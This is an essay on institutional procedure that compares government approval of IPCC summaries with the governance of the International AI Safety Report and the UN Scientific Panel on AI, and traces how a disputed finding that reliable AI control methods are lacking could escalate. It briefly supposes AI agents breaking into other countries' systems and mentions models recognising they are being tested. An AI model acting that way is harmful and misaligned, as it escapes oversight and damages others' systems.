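Governments take part in nearly every stage of an IPCC report under the rules as amended in October 2013, six months before the best-known dispute over them (IPCC, 2013). Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each working group choose among the nominees. The leaders must aim for a range of views and regions, and each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

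IPCC authors write a first draft from the published research. If a dissenting view has significant scientific support, they have to describe it and the arguments for it. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on this draft. The authors revise it and send the second draft to experts and governments together, who get at least another eight weeks to comment. Each government returns a single set of comments. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

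The scientists who chair the working group are responsible for drafting the summary for policymakers alongside the main report, and governments comment on it in writing once more before they meet. At the meeting, delegates *approve* the summary line by line but only *accept* the full report, meaning they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it in detail. The authors remain responsible for the chapters. Finally, a plenary session of all member governments accepts the summary. The plenary can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the wording.

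The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, so if delegates reword the summary, the authors may have to adjust the chapters to match, and they must list those changes in writing. The negotiation can therefore affect even the text that governments do not approve line by line.

### What happens when delegates disagree

An approval session lasts about five days and often runs through the last night. *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation of the sessions, describes the process. The chair projects the text on a screen with the current passage in yellow, and the scientists who wrote it sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the scientists say whether each one fits the chapter. The IPCC rules require only that the lead authors be consulted about consistency with the chapter. In practice the authors judge it themselves,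 though delegates sometimes challenge their rulings.

During the IPCC's 2007 assessment, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. One suggestion was to remove "very", which would have lowered the minimum probability from 90% to 66% under the IPCC's fixed definitions. The published summary kept "very likely".

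If the full session can't agree, the chair sends the passage to a contact group or a smaller huddle, which may meet in a corridor. There, delegates ask the authors what a term means and what it might imply for climate negotiations. The authors may leave the room to redraft, and delegates may phone a minister for instructions. The passage then goes back to the full session, where the same argument can start again.

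At the IPCC's 1995 meeting in Madrid, the Saudi delegation missed a contact group and then objected to the wording the group had produced. The lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper. The head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, told him that his job was to serve governments, "not to have an independent opinion". IPCC rules allow a government to have its differing view recorded, and Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

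Delegates can also delete text they can't agree on, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* explains. The authors have much less power over deletions. They can refuse a sentence that misstates their chapter, but a deletion leaves no such sentence to refuse.

Requiring consensus among many governments naturally leads to deletions. Suppose that 30 delegations each have a 5% chance of refusing every available wording of a sentence, and that they decide independently. The probability that the sentence survives is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If only two governments had to agree, it would be about 90%. Real delegations often act in blocs, which raises the odds of survival, and most sentences draw no objection. But when a sentence bears on an ongoing negotiation, several governments may well each have more than a 5% chance of refusing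 it.

### Berlin, April 2014

The best-documented deletion happened when governments were approving the 2014 report on limiting emissions by the IPCC's Working Group III. According to Knopf (2014), 235 authors from 58 countries wrote the report's 16 chapters, totaling more than 2,000 pages, and 900 outside experts reviewed them. Governments finished approving the 33-page summary in Berlin on 12 April.

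The dispute was over how to group countries. The climate convention of 1992 listed the industrial countries in an annex, and under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 only they accepted numerical limits on their emissions. By 2014 emissions in several countries outside the annex had grown rapidly, and governments were negotiating a new agreement due in Paris in 2015. The draft summary grouped countries by income rather than by the annex.

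Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, recounts that the disputed material showed industrial countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution. In the last decade, however, their emissions had begun to flatten while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Industrial countries disliked the implication that their past emissions obliged them to do more, and emerging economies did not want to accept that they accounted for most of the recent growth. Some governments also thought the income categories were too broad, since emissions depend on energy policy as well as income.

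The governments' written comments had already shown that they would disagree about which countries were responsible for emissions. The IPCC removed most of the country names before publishing the comments, but *The Politics of Approval* sorts them by the position they support. On the rich countries' side, one reviewer complained that the summary omitted a chapter's headline finding about Asian coal use. Another called it biased to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. On the other side, China objected that the draft stressed the years from 2000 to 2010 and ignored emissions per person. Another reviewer wanted to delete a phrase about rapid growth in countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not regulate.

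These comments are compatible, because a country can emit more than any other today and still have emitted less than others over two centuries, or less per person. But each measure suggests a different answer to who should cut emissions first, so including one in the summary looked like taking a side in the Paris talks.

A contact group discussed the passages for three days without reaching agreement. Delegates then removed four figures, all the related paragraphs and the summary's references to this material in the full report. The opponents of grouping countries by income, mainly developing countries with growing economies and emissions, said they worried that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations. The usual public record of these meetings does not name the countries that speak in contact groups, so it is hard to say exactly who insisted on the removals.

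Delegates also cut much of the text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write it, complained on his blog a few days later that governments had demanded changes on purely political grounds. He wrote that delegates in small closed meetings said explicitly that they wanted to protect their negotiating positions. He also sent his complaint to the IPCC's leadership and published the deleted section.

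In July the journal Science published three accounts of the dispute, all by researchers who helped write the report. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi argued that a few countries had been able to block findings that many scientists considered robust after years of work and review. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx wrote that the summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had kept every change consistent with the full report. Both claims can be true, since every sentence left in the summary may be accurate even though delegates removed the findings that mattered most for the Paris climate negotiations.

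In the third account, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval as what distinguishes IPCC reports from other technical reports. According to Pidcock, they thought the IPCC should embrace the political implications of its findings instead of trying to stay out of politics. Another possible remedy was to confine the reports to more clear-cut science, but Victor thought it impossible to separate the IPCC's conclusions from policy.

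The deleted findings remained in the full report and its technical summary, and the journal Science published the figures. But few people besides reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter, so findings left out of the summary for policymakers reach few ministers. More importantly for agreement, no government had to accept the deleted findings. Governments still concluded the Paris Agreement in December 2015 without an approved text on how to group countries, so the deal did not depend on one.

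### How approval changes a summary

Berlin was unusual, because approval normally makes summaries longer. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) found in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* that summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments grew by 17 to 53% during approval. In the sixth, the summary on limiting emissions grew from 31 to 53 pages. Governments ask for clarifications, examples and findings that the authors had left in the chapters.

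A longer summary is not necessarily weaker. *The Politics of Approval* concludes that most interventions only substitute words or reorder sentences, and that some make difficult science clearer. Researchers cannot tell from page counts how often approval lowers a stated probability or removes a finding that a government could have used. They would have to compare each finding before and after the approval session.

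Adding one word can also change the policy reading. In the sixth assessment, observers recorded Saudi Arabia trying seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions. Emissions are unabated if nobody captures or otherwise limits them at the source. A government that accepts the need to phase out fossil fuels has to stop burning them, but one that accepts the need to phase out *unabated* fossil fuels can continue if it captures the carbon dioxide. Authors may find support in their chapters for either sentence, so they cannot always choose between the two by checking for consistency with the science.

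Approval gives a say to countries that write little of the draft. In the fifth and sixth assessments, 60% of the people who drafted the summaries came from 14 countries, and 34% came from the United States, Germany and Britain alone. A developing country that disagrees with how these drafters frame a problem can challenge the framing at the approval session, where it has the same formal power as any other government.

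Participation in the approval sessions is also unequal, though. On average, 111 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attended the approval of its main synthesis reports. Most of the countries that attended at least once sent a single delegate, who cannot be in two contact groups at once. At the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the EU and its members together made 59% of the recorded interventions. India made 15% with a fairly small delegation, so a country doesn't need a large team to be influential. But when 195 governments are said to have approved a report, often a few dozen argued over the text and the others did not object or were absent.

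### Who decides in the two AI reports

Governments can choose or nominate experts for the AI assessments, but they do not approve the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts of the 2026 Safety Report. A fuller draft then went to the advisory panel of government nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. The government nominees could give only technical feedback, and Bengio, as Chair, is ultimately responsible for the report.

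| | IPCC summary | Safety Report | UN Panel report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say | Governments by consensus, with authors judging accuracy | The writers, under a Chair with ultimate responsibility | The 40 members |
| Who stands behind the text | Governments that took part in approving it | No government | The members, broadly but not on every point |
| What a government can do about a sentence it dislikes | Block it or have its own view recorded | Comment through its nominee | Nothing formal |

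Government support for the Safety Report is easily overstated. Bommasani writes that the 2025 edition had "the endorsement of 30 nations", but he goes on to describe an advisory panel that 30 countries helped to nominate. Nominating an expert does not commit a government to the report's findings. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any government that supported it. The listed nominators include China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU but not the United States. Only the British and Indian governments speak in their own names, through ministers' forewords, and neither minister promises to accept the findings.

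The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had full discretion over their report. Its disclaimer describes their agreement with the findings as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Government delegates checking every word would probably have caught the mistake. More seriously, the disclaimer doesn't show which members doubt which findings. A government that dislikes the finding on missing control methods could say that it never accepted that finding, and that its own nationals on the Panel may not have either.

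The Panel's independence was a compromise. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose role in guiding the Panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The governments then adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments decide those rules. Oweke took one side in the talks, but his account shows that many governments wanted a larger role than they got.

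Almost all of them agreed that the Panel should be independent of the technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to Oweke, so keeping governments away from the text does not keep out every interest.

### What approval would have done to the finding on control

At an approval session, a state with large AI companies could have asked the UN Panel to soften its summary's statement that control methods "are lacking" to "remain underdeveloped", the wording in a later chapter. The authors could hardly have called that wording inaccurate, since they had written it. Another state might have insisted on keeping "are lacking". If neither state gave way, delegates might have deleted the sentence, and governments would have lost one of the Panel's most important findings.

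Approval could also have improved the report. Delegates would probably have removed the passages that read like advice, such as the claim that legal incentives "are needed". They might have asked the Panel to give a probability for its warning of "catastrophic outcomes", or to state that nobody can estimate one.

Time would be a problem for any AI version of the procedure. The IPCC's minimum review periods add up to 22 weeks, though members can agree to shorten them: six for experts, eight for experts and governments together, and eight for governments to comment on the summary. In 22 weeks, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete would become about 1.7 times as long if their length doubles every seven months, and 2.4 times as long if it doubles every four. Most of the delay comes from the reviews, since the line-by-line session takes only about a week, and the Safety Report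 has reviews too. The UN Panel's members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, so even a few weeks for governments to comment would have added a lot.

Delays are more serious when governments no longer agree on how to run the process. By June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations noted, approval at the IPCC had become increasingly difficult as climate change became more politicised, and governments were in a standoff over its next reports. The two states whose consent matters most are already in a political dispute over AI.

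### Approving a sentence without accepting a reading

Governments can approve a finding about risk and still disagree about policy. Suppose the two states in the earlier example approve a finding that the probability of harm is 12 to 20%. The high-cost state, whose action threshold for the restriction was 10%, can no longer easily claim that the probability is 1%. But it has not agreed to any estimate of what the restriction would cost or how much harm it would prevent. If it decides that the restriction would cost 150 instead of 50, its threshold rises to 150 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 30%. That is above the approved range, so the state can accept the whole finding and still refuse to act.

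In 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Approving a summary therefore does not commit a government to welcoming the report, let alone to adopting a policy.

Approval may still help agreement slowly. From 1990 to 2007, Saudi delegates repeatedly challenged how certain the IPCC was that people were changing the climate. In the sixth assessment, they concentrated on how the summary described emission cuts and the future of fossil fuels. *The Politics of Approval* suggests that this shows a country can accept losing some disputes and move on to others. Stronger evidence may explain the change better than the approval of earlier summaries does. If approval did help, it took three decades to move the dispute from whether there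 was a problem to what to do about it, which is about as much as an agreed finding can achieve.

For AI, government approval would probably work best for findings that do not imply who should bear the burden of acting, such as how to define an incident or how often models recognise that they are being tested. It would work worst for findings that imply limits on the leading developers, because the states that would have to impose those limits could veto the text before anyone had proposed a policy.

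### Giving governments a say without a veto

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to run a consensus process that borrows from the IPCC. Nominations would be open, and researchers would try to agree through long discussion instead of a vote. Where they failed, they would state the uncertainty in standard terms and describe the rival views. This would help readers tell shared findings from disputed ones, which the UN Panel's general disclaimer does not do. But governments would have no ownership of the text, and Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding.

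A less familiar IPCC procedure comes closer to what the UN Panel needs. The IPCC's technical papers draw on reports it has already completed. Governments can comment on them twice, for at least four weeks each time, but do not approve the text. The authors finish the paper in consultation with the IPCC's elected leaders, who act as an editorial board. If a government still has a different view that the paper does not adequately reflect, IPCC rules provide for a footnote noting that view.

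The UN Panel could adopt something similar for its annual report. Governments would help choose the questions and comment on a draft, and the members would decide the answers. A government that rejected a finding could explain why in a signed note, but could not delete the finding. The review periods would take eight weeks instead of 22. Readers would also learn which states accept that reliable control methods are missing and which do not, although a government that wrote no note might not have read the draft.

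The members would need to resist pressure to soften findings in exchange for fewer notes. They would also need to avoid treating a note as proof that the science is in doubt, since a government may object because the finding would hurt its interests. A note puts pressure on a government only if that government minds standing alone. Saudi Arabia minded in Madrid, but the United States was evidently willing to stand almost alone in the vote on the UN Panel's members.

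## Where a dispute over interpretation goes next

A signed note records that a government reads a finding differently, but it does not resolve the difference. Governments usually try to resolve it by *escalation*, which means passing the dispute to a body with more political authority.

The higher body can clarify the finding, decide what it implies, or order someone to act. For example, the UN Panel wrote that reliable methods of control "are lacking". A body could clarify this by asking the Panel whether no method works at all or none works every time. In deciding what it implies, governments might agree that no company should release a highly autonomous system without an outside check. To order action, they would have to oblige the United States and China to impose that check. Few bodies can do all three. Scientists can explain their own findings better than any minister, but they have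 no authority to order states to act.

How far a dispute gets depends on who may refer it, what vote decides it, whether the result binds anyone, and what happens if nobody agrees. The last of these often matters more than the vote.

### Scientists and climate delegates in one room

In 2010 the parties to the UN climate convention agreed to keep global warming below 2°C and later review whether that limit was strict enough. Small island states, some of which could lose most of their land to the sea, wanted 1.5°C. For the review, the parties set up a *structured expert dialogue*. Between 2013 and 2015 about 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, presented evidence to delegates and answered their questions. Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji, a Chinese climate policy researcher, ran the sessions.

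Delegates at an IPCC approval session argue over wording because they are editing a text. In the dialogue they had no text to edit, so they could ask what a finding meant without conceding anything. Fischlin and Zou wrote the final report themselves in May 2015. They rejected the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C, called that limit a "defence line" and said less warming would be preferable. They also acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, and that deciding whether a limit is adequate requires value judgements.

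The dialogue therefore clarified the findings and made some progress towards a policy reading, which governments still had to adopt. The convention's committees postponed their conclusions in June, and in Paris that December Saudi Arabia resisted giving the dialogue's message much weight. The conference nevertheless set the goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

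The dialogue only partly explains why the Paris goal includes 1.5°C. The island states had campaigned for that limit before the review began, and by the end of the Paris talks more than a hundred countries supported them. But the dialogue had made it harder to argue that 2°C was safe, and two people from countries with different interests had signed the report. The Paris goal also doesn't specify what any country must do, since each sets its own emissions target.

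### "Welcome" or "note" at Katowice

The Paris conference asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which it delivered in October 2018. That December, at the climate conference in Katowice, the report first went to the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, a committee of all the parties that prepares decisions for the full conference. The Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked the committee to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it.

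The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for such questions, so the committee needed consensus. Under the convention's procedure, an item without consensus moves to the next session's agenda. Four of the nearly 200 states were therefore able to postpone the matter for six months.

Ministers took up the dispute in the second week. In its final decision, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use the information in it. This compromise did not clarify any of the findings or settle what they implied.

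The committee returned to the report in Bonn in June 2019, where Saudi Arabia wanted the conclusions to stress gaps and uncertainties in the science. The committee thanked the IPCC, recorded that parties had views on how to strengthen the science, and closed the item.

The finding reached policy anyway. In the same month, Britain passed a law requiring net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, on the advice of a national committee that had relied on the IPCC report. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, after the United States had changed presidents, all the parties accepted a text that used the report's figure for limiting warming to 1.5°C, a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 levels by 2030. So a failed escalation does less damage when governments that accept a finding can act on it alone. Britain could cut its own emissions, but it could not decide how an American or Chinese company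 trains its AI models.

### The test-ban treaty's route to an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much more exact procedure. It covers underground tests, which the governments behind the 1958 experts' conference never managed to ban. A network designed to have 337 stations and laboratories records shocks in the ground and sound in the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive traces. A data centre in Vienna analyses the recordings and samples and sends the results to the member states. The centre can report that an event did not look like an earthquake, but under the treaty states make the final judgement about what it was.

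A state that suspects a test can ask the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an inspection straight away. An Executive Council of 51 member states has 96 hours from the request to decide. An inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Requiring 30 votes instead of a simple majority of 26 was a late concession to China, which feared that rivals would use inspections to spy.

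If the Council approves the request, the suspected state must let the inspectors in, and they may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The Council then considers their report. The member states together can suspend a violator's rights, but for more serious punishment they can only recommend collective measures or take the matter to the UN.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, when one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council, or 39 of its 51 members, vote to stop it. With the same 29 in favour and 22 abstaining, the inspection would go ahead. However, no state used this procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so a voting rule that favours inspection does not by itself make governments willing to accuse each other.

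Nobody has ever held the test-ban vote either, because the treaty is not in force. It must be ratified by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. The monitoring network still operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Open data can also end a dispute before it reaches a council. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian test after a small shock near Russia's Arctic test site. Seismologists located the shock under the sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and the US government dropped the accusation that autumn.

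The procedure suits a question with a yes or no answer, such as whether somebody set off a nuclear explosion. It doesn't suit the question of whether reliable control methods are lacking, because governments can disagree about what counts as reliable. A better candidate would be whether AI agents developed in one country had broken into systems in another. Even then, the evidence would be harder to get, because other countries can detect an explosion's shock waves without permission, whereas an AI system's logs belong to the company that runs it.

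### From the IAEA's inspectors to the Security Council

Governments have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) route for such disputes. The agency's inspectors check that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. They report breaches to the Director General, who passes the reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board decides by majority vote whether a state has broken its obligations, and if so reports it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto.

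The agency began reporting Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2003. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, after European governments had spent two years trying to negotiate instead. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Over those three years, governments' willingness to act on the inspectors' findings changed much more than the findings did.

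In 2011, the IAEA's Board voted to report Syria to the Security Council over a building that the agency thought was very likely a secret reactor. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council, the last stage in the process, did nothing. Disputes can stall at a body with binding powers because powerful states make sure they can block it. On AI, the United States and China, the two states that any serious restriction would bind, would both have a veto in the Security Council.

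### The route for AI

No government can formally refer a disputed AI finding to anyone. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly set out a series of meetings and documents, but no procedure for carrying a disputed finding from one to the next.

A dispute over interpretation goes first to the UN Panel's exchanges with the General Assembly, held up to twice a year, and then to the Global Dialogue, where the Panel presents its annual report. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose each Dialogue's main topics and write a summary. In the second cycle, the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Any understandings the governments reach become an input to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Panel and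 the Dialogue.

The last two steps changed several times while governments negotiated the resolution. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* gives the dates of the second and third revisions.

| Text | What governments would produce | Who would lead the work |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | A "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the Compact review | Not specified |
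| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | A resolution on AI governance, adopted before the review | Two facilitators appointed for the purpose |
| Fourth revision | A declaration of common understandings, reached by "intergovernmental negotiations" | The facilitators of the Compact review |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | "Common understandings", reached by "intergovernmental consultations" | The co-chairs of the second Dialogue |

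The third revision of the UN General Assembly's draft was the most ambitious because it called for a resolution, which requires a text that governments adopt. The fourth revision replaced consultations with "negotiations" but called for only a declaration, which companies and civil society groups could also endorse. The adopted version returned to consultations. It aims for governments to "agree" on common understandings but does not require any particular document. The drafts do not record who asked for each change, but they show that governments considered firmer outcomes before choosing a looser one.

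The clause on what happens to the two bodies also changed. Under the UN General Assembly's June draft, they "shall be reviewed". Under the adopted text, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether their terms of reference continue. It is unclear what follows if the Assembly decides nothing.

Compared with the older procedures, the AI route has no clear moment of decision.

| Procedure | Who can refer a dispute | How it is decided | What the decision can do | If nobody agrees |
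|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate conference | Any party can propose an agenda item | Consensus | Set goals, invite action | The item moves to the next session |
| Test-ban treaty, not in force | Any member state | 30 of 51 votes | Oblige a state to admit inspectors | No inspection |
| IAEA Board | The Director General, from inspectors' reports | Majority of those voting | Report a state to the Security Council | Inspectors keep reporting |
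| Security Council | Any UN member, or the IAEA Board | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | Bind all UN members | No order |
| UN route for AI | Nobody, formally | Not specified | Supply an input to the Compact review | The review can proceed without it |

### The exchange with the Assembly

The Panel and the Assembly held their first exchange on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out, so no delegate could ask what a sentence in it meant. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record, each country had three minutes to speak and each group of countries had five, after which the microphone switched off. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, encouraged delegates to ask difficult questions.

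In the *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel settles scientific disagreements among its members and which misuse of its findings would worry it most. She also asked how the Panel, which must not prescribe policy, would communicate findings that "clearly point toward a needed governance response". Her last question assumes that a finding can point clearly to a response, which governments are likely to dispute.

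India took nearly the opposite position. Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, told the same meeting that the Panel should keep strictly to its mandate and not become a forum for "political negotiation or policy prescription". He also wanted equal attention for how developing countries could benefit from AI. If the Panel answered the EU's question concretely, India would have grounds to object.

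Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, had already come close to giving a policy reading when she told delegates that the window to act was open and added, "That is what we are asking you to do." She did not specify an action, so her appeal would not settle any dispute, but it shows how easily a meeting meant for explanation turns into advocacy.

The exchange could still become something like the structured expert dialogue, but it would need to take place after a report's publication, last longer, focus on a few findings and include the members who wrote the relevant passages. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders. Britain had made a more basic request in February, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. It wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence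 and differences of opinion. Without such procedures, a delegate cannot tell whether a co-chair is giving the Panel's view or a personal one.

### The first summary and the plans for 2027

The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Center found that child protection stood out among the recurring themes. It also thought that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

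A summary by two ambassadors does not commit other governments, and even its areas of "emerging convergence" may exaggerate how much governments agree. One of the four areas is respect for human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compared what delegations submitted in Geneva and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights, but Turkey, Japan, and the G77 and China did not. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in New York only weeks before, so a country can evidently support language in its own name that its bloc leaves out.

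The scholars also found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace and security. They thought universal access to AI technology, together with the capacity to govern it, was the theme that could produce commitments. That fits the UN's work on development and would give most member states something they want, but it would not help much with the control finding.

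On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to lead the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), published in November, puts the Compact review in September 2027, which would be four months after the Dialogue. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, had expected the review between October 2027 and August 2028. The Center recommends that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. It notes that the previous co-chairs found views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

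### The control finding on its way up

Suppose in early 2027 one government reads "reliable methods are lacking" as a reason for outside checks before release, and another as a reason for more research. At the next exchange, either can ask the Panel what it meant. The two co-chairs might explain that existing methods reduce the danger but fail too often to be relied on. But they don't have to put their answer in writing, and it may not represent the views of the other 38 members. The Panel could avoid this problem by publishing a thematic brief, which it may do whenever it thinks one is necessary. It published one on the Hugging Face attack within about two months.

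The finding then has to get onto the Dialogue's programme. The co-chairs would have good grounds to include it, because the Assembly listed human oversight of AI as a subject for discussion. But they have only two days, and many governments would rather discuss computing power.

The next stage is the summary, whose four areas of convergence in 2026 did not include loss of control. Civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines, including bans on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but none of the four areas contains a ban. Omissions from the summary matter because the resolution directs the co-chairs to take account of earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions when they seek common understandings, but does not mention the Panel's reports. A finding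 left out of the summary will reach the consultations only if a government or someone else raises it.

If the dispute does get that far, the most likely danger is that governments agree on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Both sides could vote for "the importance of human oversight", with one still expecting checks and the other research, and the phrase would hide their disagreement, as happened at Katowice. Governments could also fail to agree at all. The United States, which has objected to the whole process, might stay away, and then even a unanimous text would lack the support of one of the two states that matter most.

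The finding would be part of an input to the September 2027 review. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so even if a majority endorsed outside checks, no one would be obliged to introduce them. The review might also end the Panel that made the finding.

A dispute would take about 14 months from the preliminary report to go through the whole process. At the recent pace, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete would become four to eleven times as long in that time. By contrast, the test-ban treaty allows 96 hours to decide on an inspection. Its drafters settled in advance what would be decided and how the vote would work, while the AI consultations have yet to choose their questions.

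### Whether the last step should be stronger

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the Dialogue should move towards obligations and enforcement. They point out that researchers and civil society groups documented many of the harms under discussion long before Geneva, so discussing them further achieves little. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to set clear expectations for the latter, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. This division is sensible, but it would leave loss of control among the questions for debate, where stronger enforcement would not help.

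They also criticise the absence of the United States from Geneva. "Absence" is an overstatement, since a White House adviser spoke there, but they are right that an agreement without American support would have little force.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) makes a more hopeful case that the two leading states could accept outside oversight. According to the article, inspection looked politically impossible in 1953, when nuclear capability was concentrated in Washington and Moscow. Four years later the IAEA was operating, because both sides had concluded that it was better to see what the other was doing. The comparison omits that the IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, and that neither superpower opened its weapons laboratories to it. An AI agency on that model would inspect other developers but not the American and Chinese ones whose systems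 cause the most concern.

The decision rule shows why those two states would resist anything stronger. In the earlier example, the restriction was worth adopting above a probability of 2% for the low-cost state and 10% for the high-cost state. If low-cost states had the majority in a body with binding powers, the body would order the restriction at a probability of 5%. The restriction would cost the high-cost state 50 and avert an expected harm of 25. Expecting this, the high-cost state would either refuse to join or demand a veto. A veto would limit the body to ordering what that state was willing to do anyway.

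A binding last step could also damage the earlier ones. Once a finding can trigger an order, a government that fears the order has a strong reason to contest the finding. Seismologists faced this problem in 1959, when each estimate of the number of earthquakes implied a number of inspections. Delegates would ask fewer honest questions in the Panel's exchanges, and governments might press harder for control over who sits on the Panel and what it writes. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that the new UN bodies do not aim to enforce a universal approach, and that many parts of AI are already too politicised for progress among all states. The last step may have to stay weak for China and most of the other 192 members to keep taking part.

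That is a reason not to give the UN route enforcement powers now, but it doesn't justify letting governments keep their readings to themselves. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warn against consensus language that leaves "each country to interpret it alone". They propose a short list of tasks with named people responsible and a regular reporting cycle. They also suggest borrowing from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records every few years. The country under review has to respond to each recommendation by either supporting it or merely noting it.

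The co-chairs of the second Dialogue could adapt this without a new treaty. They could choose three or four of the Panel's findings and ask every government to state in writing whether it accepts each one, what it thinks the finding implies, and what it is doing in response. The Panel would correct any response that misread the science but would not comment on policy. A government could still write only "noted", or not reply. But if one government answered that it preferred research to outside checks, others could ask it a year later how much research it had funded and what the researchers had found.
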